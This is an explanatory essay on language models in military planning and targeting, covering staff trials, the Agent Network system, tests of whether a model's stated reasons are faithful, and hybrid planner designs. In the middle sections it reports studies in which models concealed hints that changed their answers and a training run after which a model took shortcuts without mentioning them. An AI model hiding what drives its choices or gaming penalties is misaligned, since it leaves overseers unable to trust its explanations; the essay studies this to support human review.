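Teams that have used language models also describe the greatest benefit in the early steps. In War on the Rocks, a faculty member and a graduate report on a joint planning team with access to such a tool. Surveys and the vendor's usage data showed that people used it most during mission analysis and less as planning went on. Those who kept using it reported better answers in the later steps. The writers suggest that persistence improved these users' results, though people may also have persisted because the tool suited their part of the work.

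An Army brigade had a similar experience during a training rotation. According to the Modern War Institute, AI helped most with work that was largely clerical and needed little judgement. The staff fed a division's order into a tool that extracted tasks, limits and deadlines. Within an hour, they had sent their battalions a complete warning order, which tells units to start preparing. The writers found the extraction faster and less error-prone than doing it by hand, but people still had to interpret and check the results.

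The two accounts are consistent. If a tool extracts a deadline of 06:00, an officer can check it against the order, but when the tool later recommends attacking from the south, the order has no corresponding line to check.

A third trial shows how hard it is to measure the benefit. Small Wars Journal describes an exercise in which 14 students did a mission analysis by hand while two others used AI agents they had built on a Palantir platform. If the pair finished sooner, the agents would account for much of the difference, but two people also spend less time coordinating than 14. Students who can build their own agents are also not typical staff officers.

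### Agent Network: options within seconds

In June 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced Agent Network, which puts more pressure on review. Its software agents continuously scan intelligence feeds and operational systems and present commanders with options, including targets, "within seconds". The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, as contractors. MeriTalk reported that the agents will also support operational planning, under human supervision.

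The announcement stresses that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision, and it promises testing, evaluation and oversight. It does not describe what a commander sees besides the options, how long a review should take, or who checks the reports that the agents passed over. Checking those reports matters because a commander who rejects a bad option still cannot choose a better one that was never shown.

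A defence intelligence official not directly involved in the programme told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026) that keeping track of how every agent performs across the department is a major challenge, and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told the publication that the danger was a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

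The logbook is the most practical of the three for someone reviewing a plan. The software around the model records which reports an agent opened and when, so a reviewer could see that the agent never opened yesterday's report on a bridge. The model's account of why it chose a target is a different kind of evidence, because the model generates it.

### A true reason that did not decide the plan

Suppose a language model's plan for the StarCraft mission sends the main force over a bridge called Wolf, and the stated reason is that Wolf is the shortest route to the objective. An operator can confirm this with the coordinates in the paper by Goecks and Waytowich. In a straight line, the far end of Wolf is 130 map units from the objective, compared with 140 for Bobcat, 149 for Bear and 170 for Lion, the other three bridges.

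The stated reason may still have had nothing to do with the choice. A language model produces text piece by piece, each depending on the text so far. Once the plan includes an order to cross at Wolf, a sensible argument for Wolf is a likely continuation, whatever led to the order. The real cause might have been Wolf's position in the prompt's list of bridges, or a similar battle in the training data. If the reason is written first, as in COA-GPT's template, it can influence the orders. But the model may already have been likely to choose Wolf and have produced a reason to match.

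A reason can therefore be true without being faithful, and the difference matters when the situation changes. An operator who believes that distance decided the route will expect the model to switch if another bridge becomes the shorter route. They may also approve later plans because the reasoning in this one was good.

### Changing one input at a time

The operator can test the reason by moving the objective. If it moves from coordinates (200, 89) to (200, 30), Bobcat becomes the nearest bridge, at 125 units, and Wolf is now 158 away. The operator leaves everything else in the prompt unchanged and asks for a new plan. These are some of the possible results, along with one from a second test that changes something the reason did not mention:

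| Change | New plan | New reason | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective moves | Bobcat | Shortest route | Distance mattered |
| Objective moves | Wolf | Better cover | Distance did not decide the first plan |
| Objective moves | Wolf | Shortest route | The reason is now false |
| Prompt lists the bridges in reverse | Bear | Fewer defenders | The order of the list mattered, and the reason hid it |

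A single pair of plans proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The operator would need to run each version of the prompt perhaps 20 times. If the model chose Wolf 18 times before the move and 17 times after it, distance made little difference. If it chose Wolf only three times after the move, distance clearly mattered.

The test can also miss a real cause. If Wolf was both the nearest bridge and the least defended, either advantage might have been enough for the planner to choose it. Moving the objective would then leave the plan unchanged, even though distance had counted. The test in the last row has a different weakness, because somebody has to suspect that the order of the list matters before they can test it.

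Anthropic researchers used the same idea in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the study didn't test them on mission planning.

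Newer models can have the same problem, and training can make it worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading the reasoning would have seen an improvement, although the model had only stopped mentioning much of the behaviour. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

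A military developer could repeat the mistake with good intentions if officers rated each plan partly on its explanation and the developer trained the next version of the model on those ratings. The explanation "this plan copies the example in the instructions" would score badly. The model might then learn to stop copying the example, or only to leave the copying out of its explanations.

Changing the inputs can also test the plan itself. Small Wars Journal reports one such test from the staff-college wargame where an AI agent judged each turn. It examined how much the outcome depended on air support and artillery. When both were marginal, friendly combat power fell to 55%. The test revealed an assumption in the officers' own analysis that they had not noticed, which was useful whether or not the agent's explanation was faithful. The test does not prove that the agent's logic was sound, although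 the journal treats it as proof, because a result can move in the right direction for reasons other than the ones the agent gave.

### Letting a planner compute the answer

A hybrid system avoids much of this testing by using the language model only for translation. The model turns the operator's question into a formal one, a conventional planner computes the answer, and the model puts that answer into words. Fouilhé and colleagues built such a system around minimal conflicts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the language model.

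In the example of the parent's afternoon, the current plan includes the children's match, and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The question translator classifies this as a "how" question about the goal of cooking. The conflict software calculates that cooking is possible only if the parent gives up the match, and a second translator turns this result into "You'd need to cancel the sports match." The reason for the answer therefore comes from the software's calculation rather than from the language model.

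The system also has a translator for new goals. It turns "never bring kids shopping" into the formula

□ ¬at(kid, store)

where □ means "at all times" and ¬ means "not". A mistake here could be serious, because the planner would give a correct answer to the wrong question. The interface therefore translates the formal question back into English and shows it to the user before the answer. For a request to deliver one package before another, the user might read that the second package must not reach Lopez until the first has reached Jones. A user who meant something else has a chance to object.

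Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system with 131 people, none of them planning experts, who had 15 minutes to find the best combination of 19 goals. One group could ask questions in their own words or pick from suggestions, while the other chose from a fixed list of question types and got answers from templates. Both groups received computed explanations, so the study measured the language model's value as an interface.

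| | Language model | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average best score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Questions asked per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but people rated the language-model version as significantly more helpful and needed half as many questions, partly because one question could trigger several calculations. In that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), but motivation may explain both.

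The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the system had translated 91 correctly. Most errors were in where the system sent the question. Sometimes it asked for an unnecessary clarification, which wastes a little time. Sometimes it treated a question as a follow-up and let the language model answer from the conversation when it should have called the conflict software. The second error is more worrying because the user sees the uncomputed answer in the same window and the same confident style as the computed ones.

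The 91% may also overstate how well the system handles free conversation. Users picked about 62% of their questions from the system's own suggestions, which should be easy to translate. If the sample had the same mix and all nine errors were in questions that users wrote themselves, the error rate for those would be about 24%.

The researchers also did not test the goal translator, which they switched off so that everyone would work on the same problem, or measure whether the final wording matched the computed answer. The language model often had to summarise long lists of conflicts, and a summary can leave out the one that the user could have resolved. Operators are better protected if they can also open the full list.

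Fouilhé and colleagues chose the hybrid design partly because language models could not plan reliably. That reason is weaker now that the best models solve some sets of formal planning problems as well as the best search planners do. The stronger reason today is explanation, because even if a language model finds the same plan as a conventional planner, only the planner can show that no plan includes both dinner and the match.

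### When the language model's word is enough

A hybrid needs a planning model, and for many military problems nobody has written one. A commander may want to know how a plan will look to an ally, or whether it leaves an enemy a way to back down. A language model can discuss these questions immediately, and GPT-4-Turbo could plan for new terrain without retraining. If commanders waited for engineers to formalise every consideration, they would have no software help with some of the most important ones.

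Defenders of language-model explanations can also point out that human staff officers do not always know why they prefer a plan. Commanders still listen to their reasons, because a reason can be useful even if the officer thought of it after forming the preference. For example, if an officer argues that a bridge is too weak for tanks, the strength of the bridge matters most.

This is a good defence of reasons that the operator can check, but it works less well for considerations that a reason leaves out. An officer who has missed the enemy artillery can answer questions about it, and the commander knows from years of experience how that officer thinks. Software can produce hundreds of plans with the same omission, each with its own persuasive reason. In the operator experiments, people rejected more bad plans when the display showed them accurate information about what the software had considered.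 A language model's explanation is not guaranteed to describe accurately what the model considered.

It can also misdirect an override. Suppose an operator wants the force to avoid Wolf and believes the model chose it for the stated reason, distance. They might spend time finding a shorter route by another bridge, and the model might still choose Wolf because of something else in the prompt. A direct constraint, "do not use Wolf", would work better because it does not depend on the reason. Separate software can then check that no unit's route crosses Wolf.

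For a decision that is easy to reverse, such as the first draft of a warning order, the model's explanation and a quick look at the sources are probably enough. For a strike or a river crossing, an operator relying on the explanation alone would have no good way to tell a sound plan from a flawed one with a convincing explanation. Someone needs to check the cited facts against their sources, and a program needs to compute the timings and routes. Anything no program covers needs to be judged by a person who has thought about the mission before reading the model's argument.
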